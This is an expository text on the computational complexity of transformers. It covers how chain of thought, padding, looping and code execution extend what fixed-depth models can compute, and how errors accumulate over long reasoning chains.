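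The same structure appears in ordinary programs, such as one that repeatedly swaps entries in a five-item list. Merrill and colleagues also prove that following a chess game is NC1-complete if each move is recorded only as the squares that a piece leaves and enters.

### Loops that need little depth

A loop in a program shows that one method is serial, but another method may be much shallower. The usual program for Fibonacci numbers starts with the pair (0, 1) and repeatedly replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b). Each step needs the result of the one before. But each step also multiplies the pair by the same matrix,

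M = ( 0 1 ; 1 1 ),

so n steps multiply it by Mⁿ. Repeated squaring finds M¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 matrix multiplications. Allender and colleagues show that uniform TC0 circuits can compute the nth power of any matrix of fixed size, provided that n is at most polynomial in the input length. The Fibonacci loop therefore needs only constant depth.

One division makes this easy to see:

1/998,999 = 0.000 001 001 002 003 005 008 013 021 034 055 …

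The blocks of three digits are the Fibonacci numbers. They begin to overlap once the numbers reach four digits, but dividing by 10²ᵏ − 10ᵏ − 1 gives blocks of k digits, so any Fibonacci number fits if k is large enough. Since division is in TC0, finding the nth Fibonacci number is too.

The squaring exercise from the first section, with 1,000 squarings modulo 1,009, has an even shorter solution. Starting from 7, the remainders are 49, 383, 384, 142, 993, 256 and 960. The next is 383 again, and the remainders repeat every six steps, so the thousandth equals the fourth, 142.

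These shortcuts depend on repeating the same operation. If every step multiplies by a different matrix of fixed size, the smallest class in which Allender and colleagues place the problem is GapNC1, slightly above NC1. Immerman and Landau's *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication* shows that when a loop multiplies a running product by the next item in a list, the difficulty depends strongly on the type of item. The problem is NC1-complete for permutations of five objects, L-complete for permutations of n objects, NL-complete for n × n matrices of true and false values, and as hard as computing determinants for n × n matrices of integers. For plain integers, a later result places it in TC0. The code looks the same in all five cases, so neither the presence of a loop nor the number of iterations indicates the depth that a problem needs.

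### Formulas, graphs and linear systems

Evaluating a Boolean formula is NC1-complete, while evaluating a Boolean circuit is P-complete. In a formula, each intermediate result feeds into only one later operation, so an algorithm can split even a formula with n levels of nested brackets near the middle and evaluate the parts at the same time. In a circuit, many later gates can use the same intermediate result, and writing the circuit out as a formula may make it exponentially longer.

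A program in which every line combines two earlier true-or-false variables is also a circuit, so a fast parallel way to run all such programs would mean that NC = P.

Graph reachability and linear algebra fall between these two extremes. Both probably need more than constant depth, but neither needs many steps in sequence. The previous section described how to find paths in a graph by repeatedly doubling their length. The method taught in school solves a linear system by eliminating one unknown at a time, so n unknowns take n rounds. But *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) lists determinants, matrix rank and linear systems among the problems in NC. Depth proportional to log² n is enough, and log² n is about 100 when n = 1,000.

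Papers on transformers often wrongly call solving ordinary linear systems P-complete. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal list "linear equalities", the task of finding an x with Ax = b, among the P-complete problems that transformers cannot solve if TC0 ≠ P. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* also calls solving linear equations P-complete. But ordinary linear systems are in NC, so they could be P-complete only if NC equaled P.

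The problem that is actually P-complete also requires that no entry of x be negative. The equations x + y = 1 and x − y = 3, for example, fail this condition because their only solution is x = 2 and y = −1. Checking the signs is easy when a system has only one solution. A system with more unknowns than equations can have infinitely many, and the difficulty is finding one with no negative entries.

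This is essentially linear programming, the problem of finding values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. An inequality such as x + y ≤ 5 becomes the equation x + y + s = 5, where s is an extra nonnegative unknown.

Even with the error corrected, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve all linear systems exactly unless TC0 = NL, because solving them is at least as hard as directed reachability. But the correction changes how much additional depth would help. Circuits of depth log² n can solve linear systems, whereas even depth log¹⁰⁰ n is not enough for linear programming unless NC = P.

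### Two open cases

Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (GCD) replaces two numbers with the smaller one and the remainder of their division, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. Each division is in TC0 but needs the previous remainder, and two n-bit numbers can require a number of divisions proportional to n. Nobody has found a much shallower method.

Sorenson (2009), in *A Sublinear Time Parallel GCD Algorithm for the EREW PRAM*, wrote that computing the greatest common divisor (GCD) was not known to be in NC or to be P-complete. The fastest parallel algorithm he cites takes time proportional to n/log n for n-bit numbers. For 1,000-bit numbers, that is about a tenth of n steps, ignoring constants. *Further analysis of the binary Euclidean algorithm* (2013) calls the GCD perhaps the simplest arithmetic operation not known to be in NC.

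Polynomial GCD parallelises well. Polynomial arithmetic has no carries between coefficients, so the problem reduces to linear algebra. *Modular composition & polynomial GCD in the border of small, shallow circuits* (2025) traces a parallel algorithm with depth log² n to 1982 and reports that recent work reduced the depth to log n, provided the coefficients come from a suitable number system. However, straightforward versions of the known parallel methods take at least n² operations, while a sequential method takes a number of operations almost proportional to n.

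Repeated squaring modulo a large number N is the other open case, and cryptographers rely on it being serial. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a computer has worked for a chosen length of time. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret primes to get N. To read the message, a solver must compute a^(2ᵗ) modulo N, and the only known general method is to square t times in a row. With a 2,048-bit N, each result can have up to 617 digits, which a model working in text would have to write out.

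The creator knows p and q, and so can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), just as Fermat's little theorem shortened the exercise with 1,009. The reduced exponent has at most 2,048 bits, so the rest takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, even if t is a billion. A solver who doesn't know the primes cannot reduce the exponent in this way, and cannot use the cycle of remainders either, because for a well-chosen N it is far too long to find.

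No proof shows that the solver needs t steps. For t up to some power of n, the problem is in P, so a proof that it is outside TC0 would also prove TC0 ≠ P, which nobody has done. Assuming TC0 ≠ P does not settle the matter for repeated squaring or the GCD, because neither is known to be P-complete. A shallow algorithm for a P-complete problem would overturn a conjecture about thousands of other problems, but one for repeated squaring might not. The main evidence against such an algorithm is that people have looked for one without success.

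### Brute-force search is wide but shallow

Some calculations take far too much work to do by hand, even though they contain no long chain of dependent steps. Factoring a 12-digit number by trial division can require testing almost a million possible divisors, but the tests are independent, so with enough processors they could all run at once. The serial depth is then one division plus the time to pick out a divisor that worked.

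An n-bit number has about 2^(n/2) candidate divisors. A circuit that tests them all in parallel has constant depth, but its size grows exponentially, and TC0 allows only polynomial size. For satisfiability, checking whether one assignment of true and false makes a formula true also takes little depth, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. Trying them all is outside TC0 because of the total work, and more layers would do little to help.

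An exhaustive search can be in TC0 when the number of candidates is only polynomial. One example is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million triples, and a constant-depth circuit can test them all in parallel. A transformer given this list has only 1,000 positions and computes about a million scores per attention head, so it may be too narrow for the task even though its depth is sufficient in principle.

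Search programs can also be deeper than brute force. A good satisfiability solver uses each failed attempt to rule out many other assignments without trying them. This can greatly reduce the total work, but it makes the search more serial because each choice depends on earlier failures.

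## What do intermediate tokens add, and how many are needed?

A written token adds serial depth because it carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Within one forward pass, a result first computed at layer 60 of an 80-layer model is available to only 20 more layers. Once the model writes the result as a token, the next forward pass can use it in all 80 layers. With a chain of 1,000 tokens, the longest path through the computation grows from 80 layers to about 80,000.

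One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, while a vector of the size considered earlier holds 65,536 bits. So chain of thought works best when each step passes a short result to the next, such as a remainder or the current order of five objects.

How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did so at around the same time in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

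### A logarithmic number of tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal show that an ordinary program can use memory proportional to t + log n to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n. The program stores the tokens and recomputes each forward pass as needed. For O(log n) tokens, this puts the transformer inside the class L. They add that such a transformer might solve L-complete problems, such as reachability in an undirected graph, which a transformer that answers directly cannot solve unless TC0 = L.

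An argument by Li and colleagues rules out that possibility. If the vocabulary is fixed, there are only polynomially many chains of O(log n) tokens, so a circuit can test them all at once. For each candidate chain, it checks whether every token is the one the transformer would generate after the preceding tokens. These checks can run in parallel because the candidate already supplies all the earlier tokens. Exactly one candidate passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. The depth stays constant, so a log-precision transformer with O(log n) tokens stays inside TC0, which is a tighter upper bound than L, and a constant-precision one stays inside AC0.

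The result is about growth rates and is of little use for judging short chains in practice. For n = 1,024, log₂ n is 10. There are 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens with a vocabulary of two symbols, but 10⁵⁰ with a vocabulary of 100,000. That number is still polynomial in n (roughly n to the power 16.6), but nobody could build a circuit that large. In an 80-layer model, ten tokens add 800 layers of serial depth, and there is no obvious feasible parallel computation that could replace them.

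Adding log n layers helps far more than adding log n tokens. As an earlier section described, a transformer whose depth grows with log n can recognise every regular language and decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected. An extra layer receives the full vectors at all n positions, while an extra token passes on only a few bits.

### A linear number of tokens

A transformer can recognise any regular language with about n intermediate tokens by writing down the state of the language's finite automaton after each input symbol. For permutations of five objects, this means writing the new arrangement after each permutation. To find the next state, the model needs the current state, which is the token it has just written, and the next input symbol, which it must look up in the prompt. A feed-forward network can then apply the automaton's rules because they form a table of fixed size.

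The lookup is harder than it sounds. At the jth token of the chain, the model has to fetch the jth symbol of the prompt, but attention computes averages, so it produces fractions such as j/i instead of whole numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, rescales a vector to a fixed length. It therefore turns (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) into the same vector as (x, 1, −x, −1), and the denominator i disappears. The dot product of the resulting vectors for two numbers q and k is

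(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. An attention head that puts all its weight on the highest score will find the matching position.

However, neighbouring numbers get almost the same score. For 1,000 and 1,001, the score falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and registering the difference takes about 41 bits. Log precision allows for this, because the number of bits needed grows only as 4·log n. In the 16-bit format float16, scores cannot separate 7 from 8. The proof shows that suitable weights exist in an idealised transformer, but real models presumably track position in a text by other means. The proof also assumes average hard attention and layers that can pick out part of a vector before normalising it. The upper bounds on what a chain can do need neither assumption.

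### Simulating a Turing machine

The same technique lets a transformer run any algorithm. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a sequential computer, has a fixed set of states, a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters, and whether the head moves one cell left or right.

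A transformer could simulate a Turing machine by copying out the whole tape after every step, but that would make the chain very long. Merrill and Sabharwal have it write only the changes, so each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose the first five steps are as follows.

| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
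| 2 | 1 | b | right |
| 3 | 2 | c | left |
| 4 | 1 | d | left |
| 5 | 0 | e | right |

The tokens do not include the cell numbers, so the model has to reconstruct them. To produce the sixth token, it does this:

1. Recover the head position. An attention head averages the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. They add up to 1, so the machine's head is over cell 1.
2. Find the last write there. The model has computed the head position at every earlier step in the same way, and the layer-norm hash picks out the steps that match, here 2 and 4. A small extra term in the attention score favours later steps, so the attention head selects step 4.
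3. Read the symbol. Step 4 wrote d. If no earlier step had visited the cell, the model would treat it as blank.
4. Apply the rules. A feed-forward network looks up what the machine does in its current state when it reads d, and the model writes the result as the next token.

The model reads the prompt as a separate input tape, using a similar lookup. Each step of the machine takes one token, so if a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with t tokens plus the tokens of the answer.

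Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, and the simulation takes roughly n² + t² steps because each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others. If t is polynomial in n, so is n² + t². Transformers with polynomially long chains therefore solve exactly the problems in P. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

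A problem in P may still take a very long chain to solve. For reachability in a directed graph, the construction needs about n² tokens, or around a million for a graph described in 1,000 tokens. A transformer may need fewer, because attention can read any position directly while a Turing machine moves one cell at a time. But Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for polynomially many forward passes would usually be impractical.

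### One token per gate

Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead of Turing machines. They prove that a constant-depth transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. The gates are numbered so that each comes after the gates that feed it. Each position's encoding stores what the next gate does and which two values it needs. Attention fetches the two values, a feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes the resulting bit. The circuit can have any depth because the values needed for each gate are already in the text.

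This construction needs only constant precision, but its vectors must grow with log n to give each position its own encoding. It also allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the position encodings. The resulting class, P/poly, is therefore non-uniform and larger than P.

In this construction, the length of the chain equals the total work, not the serial depth. Adding 1,024 numbers has a serial depth of only 10 additions, but a model that wrote down every intermediate sum would write 1,023 sums. A wider transformer can use fewer tokens, since each forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel before writing one. Li and colleagues show that if the vectors can grow polynomially with n and the numbers have O(log n) bits, a transformer that writes T tokens can solve exactly the problems that a circuit with about T gates can solve when each gate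 may compute any function in TC0.

Each token the model writes therefore allows one more TC0 computation, provided the result fits in a token. Each squaring in a time-lock puzzle is in TC0, for example, but a 617-digit result takes about 206 tokens at three digits per token. The model has to write all of them before it can start the next squaring.

### Experiments with small transformers

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks: adding numbers modulo a small integer, composing permutations of five objects, repeated squaring modulo a prime, and evaluating Boolean circuits. They varied only the number of layers; every model used vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads. Each model trained for up to a million steps on batches of 64 new examples.

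A model that trains on written steps gets more information about the task than one that sees only final answers, so better results need not come from extra serial depth. To separate the two effects, the experiment compared three conditions. In "base", the model learned to give the answer directly. In "cot", it learned to write the intermediate results and then read them back. In "hint", it received the same intermediate results as training targets but never read them.

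On permutations, models without a chain of thought usually stayed at around 20% accuracy, which is what guessing a number from 1 to 5 would give, even when they had the intermediate results as targets. Only the models with a chain of thought solved the task well. Chain of thought also beat both alternatives on squaring and circuit evaluation, by the widest margin in models with few layers. In principle, one layer is enough for squaring if the model can write out each result.

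The permutation and circuit results agree with the theory, as these problems are NC1-complete and P-complete respectively. The squaring result does not test the theory, because the version the models trained on is in TC0. All its numbers were below 1,000, so the remainders from any starting value soon begin to repeat, as in the exercise with 1,009. A constant-depth circuit can store the cycle for every pair of starting value and modulus, then work out where in the cycle the answer falls. The models' failure to answer directly must therefore have some other cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions under which cryptographers believe the problem is serial, but they still group it with the serial tasks.

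Modular addition is also in TC0, and models with few layers learned it from hints when the sequences were fairly short, but chain of thought did much better on long sequences. Written steps can therefore make a task easier to learn even when a single forward pass has enough depth to do it.

The researchers tested the models with chain of thought by giving them the correct chain, rather than having them write their own, and measuring how often they predicted every token in it. A model that makes one mistake fails this test, even if it would have recovered and reached the right answer, so the scores probably understate the benefit of chain of thought a little.

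### How short can a chain be?

The upper bounds also imply minimum chain lengths. A Turing machine can simulate t tokens in roughly n² + t² steps, so a chain cannot be much shorter than the square root of the time the problem requires. Some problems in P provably need about n¹⁰ steps on any Turing machine, so a chain for them needs about n⁵ tokens. If a problem needs much more than log n bits of working memory, the number of tokens must also be at least proportional to that memory, because a program can simulate the transformer using little more memory than it takes to store the chain. Both limits are proved without relying on any conjecture, but nobody knows how much time or memory most natural problems require.

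Testing all chains in parallel also gives a minimum chain length for parity, this time for constant-precision transformers. Testing every chain of T tokens makes a circuit exponentially larger in T but only a constant amount deeper. In the 1980s, Johan Håstad proved that a depth-D circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(D−1)) to compute the parity of n bits. The chain must therefore have at least on the order of n^(1/(D−1)) tokens. This eventually exceeds any multiple of log n, but D is likely to be in the hundreds for a model with 80 layers, so the minimum is far too small to matter for real texts.

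If TC0 ≠ NC1, O(log n) tokens are too few to compose n permutations of five objects, but n tokens are enough. A wide transformer can use fewer than n by writing one token for every log n permutations. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so a list of log n of them has 120^(log n) possible values, or about n⁶·⁹, and a table of polynomial size can hold the result for each.

Deeper models also need fewer intermediate tokens. By the formula in an earlier section, 32 layers can compose up to 64 permutations in one pass. A model with 32 layers, plus a few more to find the right block, would need about 16 tokens for a list of 1,000 permutations. The minimum chain length depends on the model as well as the problem, and deep models should be able to skip many of the steps a person would write.

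### Padding and looping

A model can also do more computation before its answer without writing intermediate results, for example by appending blank padding tokens. These tokens are known in advance, so the model can process them all in one forward pass. They add width, but no result returns to the first layer. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain why a model in a 2022 experiment did no better when it wrote a row of dots, as long as the calculation it replaced, than when it answered directly.

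*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Without padding, TC0 was only an upper bound. The proof uses the logical language described earlier, in which every TC0 problem corresponds to a sentence about positions in the text. A sentence with k variables has nᵏ possible assignments of positions to variables, and the transformer uses one padding token for each. Each token checks the sentence's basic claims for its own assignment. Then, layer by layer, attention combines the results to test whether a claim holds for some position, every position or a majority of positions.

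Padding tokens give a transformer the width it otherwise lacks to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. With one padding token for each ordered triple of positions, the model can test all the triples at once, but a list of 1,000 numbers requires a billion tokens.

Results about transformers often change with small details of the model, but this one is robust. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, show that padded transformers reach exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with logarithmic precision, whether they use softmax or average hard attention. Further precision adds nothing, and neither do longer vectors, as long as each position has at least on the order of log n bits in total. (For softmax attention, the proof lets the weights vary with the input length, provided that a program with logarithmic memory can compute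 them.)

Looping the same block of layers adds depth. If the number of loops grows with log n and the model also has polynomial padding, it can solve exactly the problems in TC1, which are those solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows with log n. These include graph connectivity and evaluating Boolean formulas. If the number of loops can grow as any power of log n, the padded model can solve every problem in NC.

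| Added to a transformer of fixed depth | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Inside TC0 |
| Polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC0 |
| O(log n) written tokens | Inside TC0 |
| O(n) written tokens | All regular languages and some problems beyond |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |
| O(log n) loops and polynomial padding | Exactly TC1 |
| Loops growing as a power of log n, and polynomial padding | Exactly NC |

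For a problem that parallelises well, looping takes far fewer steps than a chain of thought. Composing a million permutations takes about 20 rounds of looping, while the simplest chain of thought has a million tokens. Looping cannot reduce the number of steps comparably for P-complete problems unless NC = P.

Some experimental models combine features of both methods through latent reasoning, feeding the final vector of one forward pass into the next instead of turning it into a token. With the vector size used above, each step can pass on up to 65,536 bits instead of 17. This saves tokens on problems with large intermediate results, but the steps still have to run one after another. Latent reasoning also leaves no text for a person to read.

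### Chains longer than those in training

All these results concern what a transformer can compute with some choice of weights. A model trained on examples of limited length may still fail on longer ones. Li and colleagues could not have detected this because they trained and tested a separate model for each sequence length. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that if a model must also get longer inputs right, standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary again limit it to TC0, however long its chain of thought is.

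Their proof uses an idealised theory of learning in which training picks the simplest transformer that fits all examples up to a certain length. In this theory, the solutions that carry over to longer inputs are those that rely on counting and on relations between nearby tokens. A small programming language called C-RASP describes such solutions. Its programs can count the positions that meet some condition, add and compare the counts, and refer to positions a fixed distance back.

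If a C-RASP program writes the chain, all the information it uses from a prompt of length n is contained in a fixed number of counts, each with O(log n) bits. These counts determine the whole chain and its final answer, and they have only polynomially many possible combinations of values. A constant-depth threshold circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a stored table, without producing any of the chain. The table makes this a result about non-uniform TC0.

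For a problem outside TC0, therefore, no chain over a fixed vocabulary guarantees success at every greater length. The theorem does not bound how much longer the inputs must be before a model fails, and a real training procedure need not behave like the idealised one. But if non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1, the theorem applies to tasks as simple as composing permutations of five objects. The difficulty comes from finding an arbitrary position again and from finding the most recent of several matching entries. The Turing-machine construction does both at every step.

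Kraus and colleagues also show how to avoid the barrier. They give every tape cell its own "signpost" token and place these tokens next to the symbols in the prompt, so the model can find a cell by matching tokens instead of counting positions. They also have the chain record each change as a pair of old and new values. In the example above, the entries for cell 1 would be "blank to b" and "b to d". The symbol b appears once as a new value and once as an old value, while d appears once as a new value and never as an old one, so the cell must contain d. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which entry came last.

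With both devices, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length, at least in the idealised theory, and the chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. However, the vocabulary grows with the problem. The theorem still applies if the names are written as ordinary numbers, because the ten digits are a fixed vocabulary.

The format of the chain made a large difference in experiments with six-layer transformers trained on inputs up to length 30. On parity, a chain that recorded changes worked up to twice the training length, while a plain chain failed. On permutations, a chain with signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved this further. These results come from the three best runs for each format, chosen with a validation set that included longer inputs, so they show what is achievable rather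 than typical. Parity is in TC0, so the plain chain's failure on it shows that a bad format can prevent generalisation even where the theorem allows it.

Larger pretrained models also benefited, without further training. Given five worked examples with numbers as signposts, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B generally did better on permutations and Boolean formulas, especially at the longer lengths in the tested range of 10 to 30. All three models are well behind current ones, and the test used only 100 problems per length.

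A real model needs only finitely many signposts because its context is limited. Kraus and colleagues calculate that half as many signposts as context positions are enough, or 128,000 for a 256,000-token window. The format, which records changes, may be a bigger obstacle than the number of signposts. They concede that recording changes is tricky for real-world problems, where the corresponding Turing machine is not obvious.

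## If written steps suffice in principle, what does running code add?

A transformer can already solve every problem in P with a chain of thought of polynomial length, and a program that finishes in polynomial time can't solve anything outside P. Giving the model an interpreter for such programs therefore doesn't expand the class of problems it can solve. The interpreter does change how much text the model has to write, how much of that text it has to keep, and how many chances it has to make a mistake.

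### Tokens and memory

Take a 20-digit number, square it modulo a 20-digit N, and do this 10,000 times in all. A model that writes down every result writes about 200,000 digits, or about 70,000 tokens at three digits per token. That leaves out the working for each squaring, which involves a 40-digit product and a long division. In Python, the calculation is one line:

`for _ in range(10000): x = x*x % N`

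An ordinary computer runs 10,000 squarings in a few milliseconds, while a model that writes out the steps at 100 tokens per second would need about 12 minutes. Increasing the count to a million adds two characters to the program but makes the chain of written steps 100 times longer.

Once N is factored, the computation takes fewer than 200 multiplications. But a simple factoring method such as Pollard's rho can take around 100,000 steps for a 20-digit number, so a model working in text would gain nothing by factoring N first.

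Chain of thought also never frees memory. The loop overwrites x at each step, while a model keeps all 10,000 results in its context. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to mark finished pieces of reasoning, which a fixed rule then replaces with their results. They prove that such a model can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps in S cells of memory by generating O(T) tokens, with a context that never exceeds O(S) tokens. With ordinary chain of thought, the context grows in proportion to T.

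They also measured the difference on quantified Boolean formulas, which extend satisfiability with "for all" and "there exists" and take exponential time with known algorithms. With 10 variables, deletion cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649, but it does not reduce the number of tokens a model has to generate. The squaring exercise might fit in a context of a few hundred tokens, but the model would still have to generate all 70,000. Using an interpreter reduces both the context length and the number of tokens generated.

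### Errors that accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per step, a model gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and through 10,000 squarings about once in 22,000 attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

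H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, the feasible chain length H is 693 steps at 99.9% per-step accuracy and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. Making errors ten times rarer therefore makes the feasible chain ten times longer.

With code, the chance of a right answer hardly depends on t, because the interpreter executes each step with practically no errors. It depends mostly on whether the program is correct. If a model writes a correct program 95% of the time and gets each chain-of-thought step right 99.9% of the time, code is more reliable than chain of thought only for computations longer than 51 steps.

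Real errors are not independent, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked for a running total as new words arrived, one per turn, with no written reasoning. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes in later turns, so one error makes further errors more likely.

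Models that reason at length before answering did not, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. At a success rate of 50%, 2,100 steps would correspond to about one error in 3,000 steps. Newer models have replaced both and probably have lower error rates. Running totals are in TC0, so limited depth doesn't explain why models get them wrong.

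Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that pᵗ fits the accuracy of reasoning models poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text until the total crosses a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. They assume that the inaccuracies are normally distributed in q independent directions and grow in proportion to the length c of the task. For q = 2, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

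1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. The table compares the two formulas for a model that reaches 50% accuracy at the same task length under both.

| Task length, as a multiple of the length with 50% accuracy | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy by Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
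| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Under their formula, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops more suddenly, so it is hard to predict from good results on short tasks where a model will start to fail. They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well on a variety of tasks, deviated on some and failed completely on one. The good fits don't confirm the mechanism, because a version of the formula with uncorrelated inaccuracies fits about as well.

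*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the usual calculation exaggerates the problem because models often revise what they wrote earlier and only a few key tokens decide whether a long text is right. The point about key tokens is more convincing for prose than for repeated squaring, where one wrong digit in any of the 10,000 results usually ruins the answer.

A model could check each squaring by comparing the remainders of both sides after division by 9, a method called casting out nines. This catches about eight in nine random errors. If the model always does the check correctly and redoes any step that fails it, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 steps to about one in 9,000, and the chance of completing 10,000 squarings without an error rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 3. But models are not good at finding their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind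 Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that they reliably fix an error when told that someone else made it, but fail to fix the same error in their own output.

Checking from outside the model works better. On long puzzles, models fail through accumulated mistakes even when the prompt supplies the plan, according to *LEAD* (2026), which recommends splitting up the task and looking a few steps ahead to catch errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, into individual moves, of which the 20-disk version takes over a million. For each move, the system calls the model until one answer leads by a set number of votes, discarding responses that look suspicious. It solved the puzzle without an error, but it needed more than a million model calls to produce moves that a program of a few lines can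 print.

Accuracy can also fall because a single step requires more computation. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models the first g terms of a hidden Boolean formula, together with examples of its inputs and outputs, and asked for the next term. The formula is an exclusive-or of its terms, and each term is an AND of a few input bits. To find the next term, a model has to:

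1. evaluate the g known terms on every example;
2. cancel their combined effect from the output;
3. look for the bits that are 1 in every example where a 1 remains.

Everything the model needs is in the prompt, and the known terms are always correct, so earlier mistakes cannot carry over. Accuracy still collapsed as g grew, in small models and later in frontier models, unless the models could write and run code. This step consists of ANDs, a parity and more ANDs, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute it. The advantage of code can therefore grow with problem size even for problems in TC0.

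### Lin and Xu's two theorems

Lin and Xu (2025) say that *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* gives the first formal proof that tools expand what a language model can do. They prove one theorem about the probability of an output and another about its length.

The probability theorem needs a threshold because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a model could produce any text. Lin and Xu count an output as reachable only if its probability is at least some ε. They claim that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model with a tool can reach every output it can reach without the tool, plus others it can't.

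They argue that adding the tool loses nothing, because the model can ignore it. To show that the tool can help, they use a problem whose answer is H(x), where H is a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns every input a random m-bit string and always returns the same string for the same input. The tool gives the model access to H. Without it, the model can only guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for m = 256. If ε lies between the probabilities of success with and without the tool, the answer is within reach only with the tool.

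No known algorithm computes a random oracle, so this proof does not apply to a Python interpreter. H is in effect an endless table of random values, and the proof shows only that a model cannot guess an entry it cannot compute. Lin and Xu treat H as an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256. But SHA-256 is a published algorithm that applies 64 rounds of simple operations to each block of input. A model could work through these in a chain of thought, and its chance of success would depend on its error rate instead of being 2⁻²⁵⁶.

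The theorem better describes tools that supply information. *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* proves, for example, that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store in its weights but not how many it can look up.

The argument that nothing is lost also has a gap. A model that sometimes calls the tool has less probability left for solutions written entirely in text, and the probability of some of these solutions could fall below ε.

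The length theorem is closer to the squaring example. Lin and Xu count all the tokens a solution uses, including the prompt and whatever passes into and out of the tool. Two solutions follow the same strategy if they carry out the same core algorithm, and a strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one version that uses no more than B. They prove that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, once the problem is large enough, more strategies are feasible for a model with a tool than for one without. This is because the number of tokens needed to simulate the algorithm in text grows with the problem size n and eventually exceeds B, while the program has a constant length.

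That is nearly true of repeated squaring. The input is three numbers, the output is one, and the program grows only by the digits needed to write the number of repetitions. It is not true of many other problems, because the model also has to pass the data to the program. For example, a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a matrix with a million entries. Lin and Xu say that solving it takes only a few tokens with a call to a numerical library, but this requires the matrix to be in a file that the interpreter can read. Otherwise the matrix has to appear in the prompt and again in the program, and Lin and Xu's definition counts the tokens in both.

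A model limited to 256,000 tokens, with one token per number, could copy a matrix of about 350 × 350 into a program. Gaussian elimination in text writes about n³/3 numbers, so it would reach the token limit at about 90 × 90. Code therefore has a clear advantage only for matrices between these two sizes. For a task such as sorting a list, where the written work is hardly longer than the input and output, code may save few tokens.

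The theorem also compares strategies rather than problems, so a model without enough tokens to simulate a loop might still find the answer another way, as with the short cycle of remainders modulo 1,009. The claim that a simulation in text needs a token for every step is an assumption, since one forward pass may do several steps. Proving that a problem needs a long chain takes a separate argument, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite work that establishes such lower bounds for several natural algorithmic problems.

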